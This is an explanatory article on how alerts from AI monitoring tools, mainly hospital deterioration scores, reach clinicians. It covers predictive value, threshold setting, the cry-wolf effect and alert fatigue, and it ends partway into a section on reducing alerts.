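# Decision-support displays for AI monitoring tools: alerts, probabilities, past cases and expert judgement

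## How a monitoring system's output reaches a human decision

AI monitoring tools monitor patients, card payments, computer networks, machinery or airspace, estimate how likely a problem is, and report to a person who decides what to do. A decision-support display is the part of the tool that person sees or hears. It may be a message on a phone, a percentage beside a name, a screen of trends or a set of similar past cases, and people can act quite differently on the same estimate depending on which they get. The problem is older than machine learning. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed flight decks, automated factories and power-plant control rooms as systems in which a machine monitors the process and a person responds to the machine. Today most of the field evidence comes from hospitals.

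### From patient record to bedside

CHARTwatch is an early warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto that flags patients on the general internal medicine ward who are likely to die or need intensive care. *From compute to care* (Pou-Prom, Murray and colleagues, 2022) describes how the hospital built it and put it into use in 2020.

Every hour, a script pulls the age, sex, laboratory results and vital signs of each patient on the service, about 84 people on an average day. The raw records contain mistakes, including a body temperature of 700 °C, so the script trims extreme values and fills gaps with the last known measurement. A statistical model turns the result into a risk score that also reflects how the patient's condition has changed since admission. Two cut-offs sort patients into low, medium and high risk. When a patient enters the high-risk group, the system sends an alert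 to the phones of the medical team and the charge nurse. To limit alert fatigue (people responding less after seeing many alerts), it sends no more alerts about that patient for the next 48 hours. The risk group also appears on the doctors' handover list, and charge nurses receive it by email twice a day, when they assign nurses to patients.

An alert doesn't help a patient until a doctor or nurse reads it, judges whether the patient is getting worse, and acts. The hospital's protocol calls for vital signs every four hours after an alert. Staff did this after 65% of alerts in the first months and after 74% in the winter of 2021–22. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reports that unanticipated deaths on the ward fell by 26% after the system's launch. Patients were not randomly assigned to the system, so other changes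 over the same years may explain part of the fall.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that the physician sees the alert but the outcome is the patient's, so the tool can affect the outcome only through the physician's decision. This step is easy to overlook when a vendor quotes a model's accuracy. Many alerts may not lead to action. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) followed a Korean hospital whose system uses four vital signs to compute a score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 95. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in only 48.4% of the 2,906 admissions with an alert.

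Other fields follow the same sequence. A bank's model scores a card payment for fraud, and a person approves or refuses it. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that guards an organisation's network, software flags suspicious traffic and an analyst decides whether to escalate it. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes these analysts as overwhelmed by alerts of inconsistent quality, often with too little context to judge them.

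Three forms of display recur across these fields. An alert signals that the estimate for one case has crossed a threshold. An interruptive alert also stops the user's work until they respond. A dashboard stays open and summarises many cases or variables, much as the CHARTwatch handover list does for a ward. A similar-case display shows past cases, usually with their outcomes, beside the current one.

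### Why most alerts can be false

An alert is a hit if the patient deteriorates and a false alert if the patient stays stable. A miss occurs when a patient deteriorates without an alert. Sensitivity, or the hit rate, is the share of real problems that trigger an alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that don't trigger one.

A nurse who receives an alert needs to know how likely it is to be real. This probability is the alert's positive predictive value (PPV), and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often the problem occurs among all the cases monitored. Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity monitors 10,000 patient-days, and patients deteriorate on 1% of them. The tool correctly flags 90 of the 100 days with deterioration, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 days without it, so the PPV is about 8%.

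| | Patient deteriorates | Patient stays stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 hits | 990 false alerts | 1,080 |
| No alert | 10 misses | 8,910 correct silences | 8,920 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts are real, about 8%. With b for the base rate, the general formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Perfect sensitivity would add only ten hits and raise the PPV to just 9%. Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to 99 and raise the PPV to 48%. The PPV would also be higher on a ward where the condition is more common. At a base rate of 10%, the original tool would produce 900 hits and 900 false alerts. Even a very good detector can produce mostly false alerts when problems are rare. In *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals* (Bustamante and Bliss,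 2005), students used a simulated engine monitor that caught 99% of faults and had a false-alert rate of 5%. At a 1% base rate, each half-hour session contained 82 false alerts and 18 true ones.

Real hospital tools look much like the invented one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores on 362,926 hospital stays at seven hospital campuses in the Yale New Haven system. The figures imply that about 1.1% of observations were followed within 24 hours by a death or a transfer to intensive care, which is the base rate. At cut-offs with about 50% sensitivity, the widely available Epic Deterioration Index had a PPV of 6.3%, and eCART, a machine-learning score, had a PPV of 17.3%. Most of that gap comes from specificity, which was 91.5% for the Epic index and 97.2% for eCART. Some of the paper's authors work for AgileMD,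 the company that sells eCART.

Published figures also depend on what researchers count. The Epic index at that cut-off caught 50.7% of cases when counted per observation. When counted per hospital stay, it raised an alert at some point for 82% of the patients who deteriorated, and the PPV was about 11%. CHARTwatch's PPV in live use was 27%, at an average of 2.6 alerts a day, counted per stay and using a broad definition of deterioration that includes transfer to palliative care. The response to an alert can distort this PPV, because an alert can prompt the transfer that later marks it as correct, and good treatment after an alert can make a true warning count as false.

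### Where to put the threshold

Lowering the threshold catches more problems and produces more false alerts, so the right setting depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of a real problem, C_F the cost of a needless response and C_M the cost of a missed event. Responding is a mistake only when there is no problem, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. Holding back has an expected cost of p × C_M. Responding is cheaper when

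p × C_M > (1 − p) × C_F, which rearranges to p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the classic general account of how to set a decision threshold from the costs of errors. The costs of a false alarm (C_F) and a miss are both measured as regret, the extra cost of the wrong action over the right one, so C_F does not include the cost of treating a patient who needs treatment. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example. If missing a cancer does four times the harm of a needless invasive procedure, the threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and a patient should have the procedure only if their risk of cancer is higher than that.

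It can therefore be rational to act as if the less likely possibility were true. Elkan gives the example of a bank refusing a large card payment that is probably legitimate. He assumes that the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate one. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. With these numbers, the formula gives a refusal threshold of about a 15% probability of fraud for a $100 payment and just under 4% for a $1,000 payment.

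Medical thresholds move in the same way. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (Bench, 2026) calculates them for a wearable device that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. Under a deliberately simple cost model, the threshold for follow-up is 0.381 if a missed patient's assumed yearly stroke risk is 2.5%, 0.293 if it is 3.7%, and 0.218 if it is 5.5%. A reading of 0.30 would justify follow-up for the two higher-risk groups but not for the lowest.

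The same reasoning applies to the nurse with the buzzing phone. If she has only the bare alert, the probability is 8.3%, and responding is worthwhile only if a miss would be more than 11 times as bad as a needless response. Whether that is true depends on the response. It is very plausible for a quick look at the patient, but may well not be true for a transfer to intensive care.

The CHARTwatch team set its alert cut-offs according to how many false alerts clinicians would tolerate. Doctors and nurses recommended two for each true alert, and Pou-Prom and colleagues aimed for a PPV of 40%. The system achieved 27%, or nearly three false alerts for each true one. A PPV target is looser than the cost formula, because PPV averages over all alerts while the formula applies to the weakest alert that still deserves a response. If one alert in three on a ward is true, some of the alerts will usually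 have a much lower chance of being true.

All of this assumes that p is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows that decision curves and cost curves, two common methods of judging clinical models, use the same cost-based threshold and both assume perfect calibration, which real models are unlikely to have. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) tested language models for emergency triage and found that the threshold needed to achieve the same stated trade-off could differ between models. It suggests fitting the threshold on a modest sample of cases that the hospital's own clinicians have reviewed.

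A change in base rate alone can spoil a model's calibration. Suppose a model trained on data in which half the cases are positive gives a patient an 80% probability of being positive, or odds of 4 to 1. On a ward where 1% of cases are positive, those odds should be divided by 99, which gives a probability of about 4%. Elkan proves the general rule for this correction, assuming that only the base rate has changed.

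### The person as a second detector

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell problems from non-problems from how ready the observer is to call something a problem. According to Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, one of its attractions is that the same measures apply to a person, a machine, or the two together. With z for the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

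d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alert rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alert rate)]

The false-alert rate is the share of problem-free cases that trigger an alert, or 1 minus specificity. In the theory, the evidence for each case is a point on a scale, and problem cases lie higher on average. If both groups form bell curves of equal spread, d' is the distance between their centres. The criterion c is the point above which the observer says yes, so an observer with a lower c is more willing to say yes. The invented hospital tool has a d' of 2.56 and a c of zero.

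Applying these formulas to the rates that Edelson and colleagues published separates the two properties cleanly.

| Score and cut-off | Hit rate | False-alert rate | PPV | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic index, 41 | 50.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| Epic index, 54 | 24.2% | 1.6% | 14.5% | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| eCART, 94 | 52.2% | 2.8% | 17.3% | 1.97 | 0.93 |
| eCART, 97 | 42.5% | 1.6% | 23.3% | 1.96 | 1.17 |

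Raising the cut-off moves c and more than doubles the Epic index's PPV, but it hardly changes d', the index's ability to tell cases from non-cases. The hospital gets fewer false alerts but misses more cases.

The person who receives the alert is a second detector, with their own d' and criterion. Suppose a nurse checks all 1,080 alerts in the invented example, confirms 80% of the real ones and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones. She responds to 72 real problems and 99 false ones, so 42% of her responses are warranted, compared with 8% if she responded to every alert. However, she and the model together catch only 72% of deteriorating patients, while the model alone flagged 90%. This assumes that her errors are independent of the model's. If she judges from the same vital signs that the model used, she will tend to make errors on the same patients, and the gain will be smaller.

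A person's hit rate can also vary with workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) measured people's hit and false-alert rates at different workloads in a simulated combat task, where they labelled objects as hostile or not. Perfect use of the decision rules would have given 87% hits and 4.6% false alerts. Each judgement took between 9 and 15 seconds, which limited how many cases a person could handle. The experimenters used the measured rates to decide which cases to refer to a human.

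### Compliance and reliance

People respond to a monitoring system even when it is silent. Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means refraining from action or checks when none does. Joachim Meyer suggested this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In theory, compliance should depend on the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, and reliance on the negative predictive value, the share of silences that are correct.

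*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) tested both responses with 56 students who ran a simulated chemical plant while doing mental arithmetic. A red light marked a container as faulty and a green light marked it as sound, and the students could not check the containers themselves. The detector always had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alert rate of 40%. The experimenters varied only the base rate of faults, so the PPV ranged from 10% to 90%.

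By the second block of trials, students answered about 16% of red lights when the positive predictive value (PPV) was 10%, and nearly all of them when it was 70% or 90%. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the threshold for answering was a PPV of 50%. Below that, students would have scored best by ignoring every red light, but many did not. Of the 35 students with a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of red lights, 16 answered some and skipped others, and three answered practically all. Manzey and colleagues suggest that many were reluctant to disregard a warning outright.

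Reliance held up better, as students mostly left green lights alone until the base rate was so high that a green light was correct only 41% of the time. In the 10,000 patient-days above, by contrast, silence from the hospital monitor is correct 99.9% of the time. That makes silence feel safe, but the monitor still misses ten deteriorations, a tenth of the total. A nurse who skips her usual checks because the phone is quiet will miss those patients too.

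Researchers disagree about whether the two responses are separate. Some experiments that Manzey and colleagues review found that false alerts reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance, as Meyer's account predicts. Others found that false alerts reduce both. If false alerts do reduce both, a hospital that lowers its alert threshold to catch a few more patients may end up with staff who ignore alerts and also don't trust the system when it gives none.

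## What alert fatigue is and what causes it

Hospitals usually blame alert fatigue when doctors and nurses stop answering alerts. The term is common in research on medical software, but few researchers have said how to tell whether a ward has it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews for an operational definition, or explicit criteria for deciding that alert fatigue is present. They found only one, in a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue.

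### Competing definitions

Twelve of the reviews counted alerts, ten gave override rates (the share of alerts that staff dismiss without doing what they advise) and ten gave acceptance rates. Only three separated appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones. The number of alerts shows how much staff have to deal with, but neither it nor the override rate shows whether they have stopped paying attention.

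Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences such as seasonal changes in workload. Suppose nurses on a ward respond appropriately to 70% of alerts in the first three months and to 50% for the rest of the year, with similar patients and staffing. Under this definition, the ward would have alert fatigue, measured by the 20-point drop. The proposal is still untested and has practical problems. Someone has to judge whether each response was appropriate. A hospital that has run alerts for ten years may have no baseline from before the decline, and a doctor who got used to dismissing alerts at her last hospital would show no decline at her new one.

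Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, treat alert fatigue as a state of mind that comes in degrees and that behaviour doesn't reliably reveal. They interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. Some no longer noticed certain alerts, and one called alerts "part of the furniture". Others recognised an alert from its title or colours and dismissed it without reading the rest. They often considered this efficient and didn't feel fatigued. Ambiguous or slow alerts that took effort to understand consistently felt fatiguing, and some doctors eventually coped by dismissing those quickly too. All 20 were affected to some degree, but none described being fatigued by every alert.

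The two definitions can give different results for the same doctor. A doctor who reads every confusing alert to the end and answers correctly, but is exhausted afterwards, has alert fatigue by Newton and colleagues' definition but not by Ray and colleagues'. A doctor who used to read alerts and now dismisses them all, including the important ones, has it if it is measured by declining responses, although she might deny it. The decline in responses is probably the more useful measure for a hospital worried about missed deteriorations. Interviews are better for finding out why responses declined, but doctors can't report alerts they never noticed, and Newton and colleagues had no software logs to compare with what the doctors told them.

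Researchers have attributed alert fatigue to false alerts, repetition, workload and the effort each alert takes. The right remedy depends on the cause. A more accurate model, for example, would reduce false alerts but would do little for a doctor who has too many patients.

### False alerts and the cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to answer alerts slowly, or not at all, after many false ones. If it is the main cause of alert fatigue, people should respond less as the share of alerts that are correct (the positive predictive value, or PPV) falls, even when the number of alerts stays the same. Laboratory experiments mostly support this. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), student pilots did a tracking task similar to flying while an alert warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. When the alert was more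 prone to false warnings, the pilots complied with it less and did better at the tracking task.

In the simulated chemical plant of Manzey and colleagues, many students ignored nearly all of their alerts when half or fewer were real. This may look like inattention, but no other policy would have scored better, because they had no way to tell a real alert from a false one. Suppose that a share p of alerts is real and that a person answers a share q of them at random. The share of correct decisions is

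q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p), which rearranges to (1 − p) + q × (2p − 1).

When p is below 50%, 2p − 1 is negative, so each extra answer lowers the expected score and the best policy is to answer no alerts. When p is above 50%, the best policy is to answer all of them. Answering only some alerts never has a higher expected score than the better of these two policies.

However, people often answer only some alerts. In probability matching, a person's response rate follows the PPV, so they answer about 30% of alerts when about 30% are real. The formula shows how much this reduces their accuracy.

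| PPV | Correct if the person answers none | Correct if the response rate matches the PPV | Correct if the person answers all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| 30% | 70% | 58% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% | 90% |

The students who answered only some alerts tended to answer more than probability matching predicts. Those whose alerts had a PPV of 30% answered 47% of them on average, and those whose alerts had a PPV of 50% answered 66%.

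In the table, as in the experiment, a miss and a needless response count as equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10% under the formula given earlier, and a person should answer every alert when the PPV is higher than that. Ignoring alerts can therefore be reckless in a power plant even if it is rational in an experiment. Where misses are very harmful and nobody can check whether an alert is correct, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring people to answer every alert, as airline pilots already do with collision-avoidance warnings.

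The students' behaviour is hard to call fatigue. They practised with the alerts, the experimenters then told them the exact rates of hits and false alerts, and each block of trials lasted only about 13 minutes. The students knew that many of the alerts were false, and they would still have known this after resting.

In three further experiments, Manzey and colleagues let students check a container before deciding. In the first, with 80 students, a check took about eight seconds, interrupted the arithmetic task and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even students whose alerts had a PPV of 10% checked nearly every alert, and they made the right decision on 98% of them. Those whose alerts had a PPV of 70% more often acted without checking and got only 82% right. But checking took time, so at PPVs of 50% or less, students completed about 61 arithmetic problems,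 compared with about 75 when they had no option to check.

Another group of 60 students had a harder check that took about 14 seconds, and they checked only slightly less often. Giving 60 students an additional task had a larger effect. The cry-wolf effect returned at a PPV of 10%, where the group of 12 students ignored most alerts and three of them ignored more than 90%. At PPVs of 30% and 50%, checking was still the most common response.

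Nurses can usually go and look at the patient, so the experiments that allowed checks resemble a ward more closely than the one that didn't. These experiments suggest that nurses will keep checking unless they are busy and the PPV is very low. Hospital nurses often face both conditions. The Epic Deterioration Index had a PPV of 6.3% at the lower cut-off described earlier, and looking at a patient takes longer than eight seconds. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviews 48 studies of alerts from vital-sign monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 reported positive effects and four reported a mixture. Several studies linked frequent false alerts to weaker responses, and in some cases staff deliberately switched alerts off.

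Air traffic controllers seem to cope better with false alerts. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 alerts that warned of aircraft getting too close to each other. 45% of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they neglected true ones or responded later. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

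This evidence is valuable because it comes from professionals at work, but it covers a mild case. More than half of the alerts were true, and controllers watch the radar themselves, so they can often judge a conflict without the alert. The comparison also covered only five facilities, according to the team's conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), so it is a weak test of whether more false alerts lead to slower responses.

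False and nuisance alerts can be much more common in other airspace. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months, and experts classified 313 of them as false. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route control were nuisances. Their estimate depends partly on whether and when controllers responded, so we can't use it to tell whether controllers were also neglecting real conflicts. Controllers' good record with mostly true alerts is little evidence of how a nurse will respond when one alert in twelve is true.

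### Repetition of the same alert

A repeated alert may lose its effect because people get used to it, which researchers call desensitisation. The alert may also give them no new information. A doctor who has already decided that a patient can safely take two drugs together learns nothing from seeing the same warning at the next prescription.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. They received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and practically none of the drug warnings. About 26% of a typical clinician's reminders and 32% of their drug warnings repeated an alert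 the clinician had already received for the same patient that year.

Clinicians accepted 10% fewer reminders for each increase of five percentage points in the share that were repeats, after adjustment for other differences such as how ill their patients were. By that estimate, a clinician with 35% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 16.5%. Half of the clinicians fell between those two figures.

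The first response to an alert strongly predicted the later ones. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who accepted it. For drug warnings, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Clinicians may simply have been standing by an earlier decision. The main result is also harder to interpret because a reminder that a clinician declines may well reappear at the next visit. Low acceptance could therefore cause repeats as well as result from them, and comparing clinicians can't separate the two effects.

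If desensitisation occurs, a new alert should be most effective soon after its launch and then become less so. Ancker and colleagues had enough data to test this on six new reminders. Only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for older patients, became less effective, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

Six reminders are not many, and some evidence points the other way. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, studied alerts that asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial. According to Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials*, 178 doctors responded to about 50% of the alerts at first and 30% to 40% after 36 weeks. The 907 alerts came to only about five per doctor, so these alerts alone can hardly have overwhelmed anyone. The doctors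 may have lost interest, or they may already have considered the most suitable patients. *Provider interaction with an electronic health record notification* reports a similar limit for an alert about end-of-life planning and study referrals, with no further referrals after the fifth notification.

### Workload and effort

Ancker and colleagues found that clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year accepted about the same share of alerts as the others, which is evidence against workload as a cause of alert fatigue. But acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. They also cite a randomised trial of public-health messages by Baseman and colleagues, in which the odds of remembering a message's content fell by 41% for each additional message per week. However, earlier work that Ancker and colleagues review found no relation between the volume of drug alerts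 and the override rate.

Visits per year are a poor measure of how busy a doctor is when an alert appears, and the New York records contained nothing on interruptions or time pressure. The extra task in the chemical-plant experiment did raise the load at that moment, and students ignored more alerts. Similarly, one of the Australian doctors told Newton and colleagues that fatigue "comes in waves" when tasks pile up, and others found it worse on after-hours shifts. These doctors were also dealing with pagers, phone calls, emails and WhatsApp messages, which aren't included in a count of software alerts.

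Logs of what doctors do don't always match these accounts. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026) describes a trial that used alerts to recruit patients with heart failure. Doctors who received a trial alert saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on the same day, and it took 1,191 trial alerts to enrol 23 patients. The share of alerts that arrived out of hours did not differ significantly between doctors who gave a definite answer and those who dismissed the alert. This is only one alert in one trial, but it is a reason not to assume that night shifts affect how doctors respond to alerts.

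The effort each alert takes is the least tested explanation. Doctors in the Australian interviews complained of allergy and interaction warnings that looked alike, and of alerts that made them cancel an order and search another part of the record before they could continue. Some of the more senior doctors said alerts had become less tiring with experience, because they now knew what to do with them. The experiment with longer checks gives only weak support to this explanation, since students tolerated nearly double the effort. But they did so for a single session, and doctors may become less tolerant of slow alerts after seeing dozens of them.

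Some differences in how people respond to alerts probably have little to do with tiredness. After adjusting for other factors, Ancker and colleagues found that nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings. They suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Newcomers also learn to dismiss alerts by watching colleagues do it. When an alert goes to a whole team, each member may see it as "everyone's job", as one doctor told Newton and colleagues, and leave it to the others.

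### What override rates show

Much of the case for widespread alert fatigue comes from override rates, which are high almost everywhere. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found override rates of 46.2% to 96.2% in 23 studies of various kinds of medication alerts.

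A high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, because many overrides are correct. The patient may have taken the drug for years without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to monitor the risk. Nanji and colleagues' study of outpatients from 2009 to 2011, which Poly and colleagues list, shows that the override rate is not very informative by itself. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that reviewers judged inappropriate.

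| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | All alerts wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings at almost the same rate. Nearly all the allergy overrides were reasonable, but most of the kidney overrides were not, so a hospital that looked only at override rates would think both types of warning had the same problem.

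Ray and colleagues point out that general fatigue should produce similar override rates for every type of alert. When the rates differ as much as they do here, doctors may be choosing between alerts and misjudging some of the risks. A doctor who underestimates the danger of an interaction needs a clearer explanation of how serious it is, and showing her fewer alerts might not help.

It is also difficult to judge whether an override was appropriate. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewed 496 drug-interaction overrides by the 62 primary care providers who overrode most often, and judged 68% of them appropriate. More than a quarter of the inappropriate overrides put patients at risk of a sharp fall in blood pressure. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers judged only 12% of interaction overrides from the same three years appropriate. Prescribers' behaviour seems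 unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the reviewers probably applied different standards. Across the studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

An overridden alert may still have been useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) notes that a physician may dismiss a warning while prescribing and then act on it later, for example by stopping one of the drugs or ordering an electrocardiogram. The software still records an override. Researchers have to follow patients afterwards to know whether overrides harm them, and only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

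## Ways to reduce alert fatigue and how well they work

Hospitals can reduce alert fatigue by turning some alerts off, making them harder to trigger, or changing when, how and to whom they appear. Most studies of these methods cover one hospital, and many measure only what users click. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026), a review of ways to prevent harm from drugs, found only single-site evidence that it is feasible to sort alerts into tiers by severity, require users to give reasons for overrides, or suppress alerts using machine learning.

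### Removing alerts

Deleting an alert that rarely changes a decision immediately reduces interruptions. It may also make the remaining alerts more effective, because a larger share of them will deserve attention. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gunma University Hospital in Japan removed two interruptive alerts at the start of 2022. One announced that a prescription contained a "powerful drug" and required no action. The other warned that the hospital would receive less money for a prescription with seven or more drugs. Together they had interrupted physicians about 13,000 times a month. In a survey of 150 prescribers at the hospital, 81% called the number of alerts excessive and 55% said they sometimes dismissed alerts without checking their content.

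The study's abstract reports no significant change in prescribing, but the detailed results show some change. The share of prescriptions with powerful drugs did not jump immediately, but its trend turned slightly downwards. The share with seven or more drugs immediately rose by about half a percentage point, a statistically significant increase. Takizawa and colleagues suggest that COVID-19 emergencies in 2021 may have distorted the comparison, and they had no second hospital to compare with. The payment warning may therefore have had a small effect on prescribing.

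The hospital observed no patient harm linked to the removal. This makes frequent harm unlikely but is weak evidence against rare harm. If harms occur independently and none occurs in a year, the true average could still be as high as three a year (the upper 95% confidence limit, because e⁻³ is about 5%). This limit holds only if staff would have noticed every harm and traced it to the missing alert. The hospital's software also didn't record how physicians responded to alerts, so nobody knows whether they paid more attention to the remaining ones.

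These two alerts were easy candidates for removal because neither warned of an immediate danger. Drug-interaction warnings are harder to remove because physicians disagree about which ones are safe to drop, according to *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support*.

Even useless alerts can be hard to remove. Khan and Schnipper (2026), in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 22 people who receive, design or approve alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. A team there meets monthly to review alerts that users almost never accept, usually 1% of the time or less. It retires zero to two a month, out of thousands. The team has to consult the committee that approved the alert, and committees are often reluctant to remove one, since people responsible for safety worry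 more about a missing alert than about hundreds of unnecessary ones.

### Raising the threshold

A higher threshold means fewer alerts but more misses. The table shows how many of each to expect, applying the figures Edelson and colleagues published for the Epic Deterioration Index to 10,000 observations, 110 of them in the 24 hours before a death or a transfer to intensive care.

| | Cut-off 41 | Cut-off 54 | Change |
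|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 56 | 27 | −29 |
| False alerts | 841 | 158 | −683 |
| All alerts | 897 | 185 | −712 |
| Missed deteriorations | 54 | 83 | +29 |

The higher cut-off removes 79% of all alerts, including about half of the true ones. The hospital avoids between 23 and 24 false alerts for each extra miss, so the change is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 23 times as bad as a false alert. A patient missed at one observation may still trigger an alert a few hours later.

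This calculation assumes that staff answer every alert. If they are fatigued, a higher threshold might catch more deteriorations because staff may respond to a larger share of alerts. Suppose they act on a share r of the true alerts at the lower threshold, and so catch 56 × r deteriorations. At the higher threshold they can catch at most 27, even if they act on every alert. Raising the threshold can therefore catch more deteriorations only if r is below about 48% and the share they act on then more than doubles. On most wards, raising it is more likely to free time for other work than to catch more deteriorations.

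A more accurate model avoids much of this trade-off. On the same observations, eCART with a cut-off of 94 would produce about as many true alerts as the Epic index with a cut-off of 41, but only a third as many false alerts.

### Tailoring alerts to the patient or user

Many alerts are false because the rule behind them ignores something obvious about the patient. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* (2024) gives the example of a cholesterol-screening reminder for a patient in a hospice. *On the alert* (2013), the report of a European workshop, mentions a warning that two drugs together may cause too much sedation. The warning matters in general practice but is rather meaningless for a patient under anaesthetic. Excluding such cases removes false alerts without losing any useful ones, as long as the exclusion is right.

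The best evidence for tailoring alerts comes from a randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units, which Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues report in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care*. All the units switched, at different, randomly chosen times, to showing doctors only the drug-interaction warnings that mattered in intensive care (a stepped-wedge design). According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, the trial included 9,887 patients, and the number of high-risk drug combinations they received fell by 12% to 14%. Staff also monitored more of those combinations properly. These results are more persuasive than a higher acceptance rate because they concern the drugs that patients received.

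Tailoring works only if the patient's record is accurate. Clinicians at Brigham complained of allergy warnings for drugs that a patient had taken several times without trouble, and for opioids because someone had long ago recorded itching as an allergy. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) proposes identifying such false alerts from evidence that the patient has tolerated the drug.

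Some of the Brigham clinicians wanted to choose their own alerts, which is riskier because people may turn off the warnings they most need. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, doctors wrongly overrode 69% of kidney warnings, and a doctor who thinks these are a nuisance would probably turn them off. Khan and Schnipper also suggest letting a clinician change the sepsis threshold for one patient, such as someone with heart failure whose blood pressure is always around 90/50. This would stop a daily false alert, but if that patient developed sepsis, the alert would come later.

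### Matching the interruption to the risk

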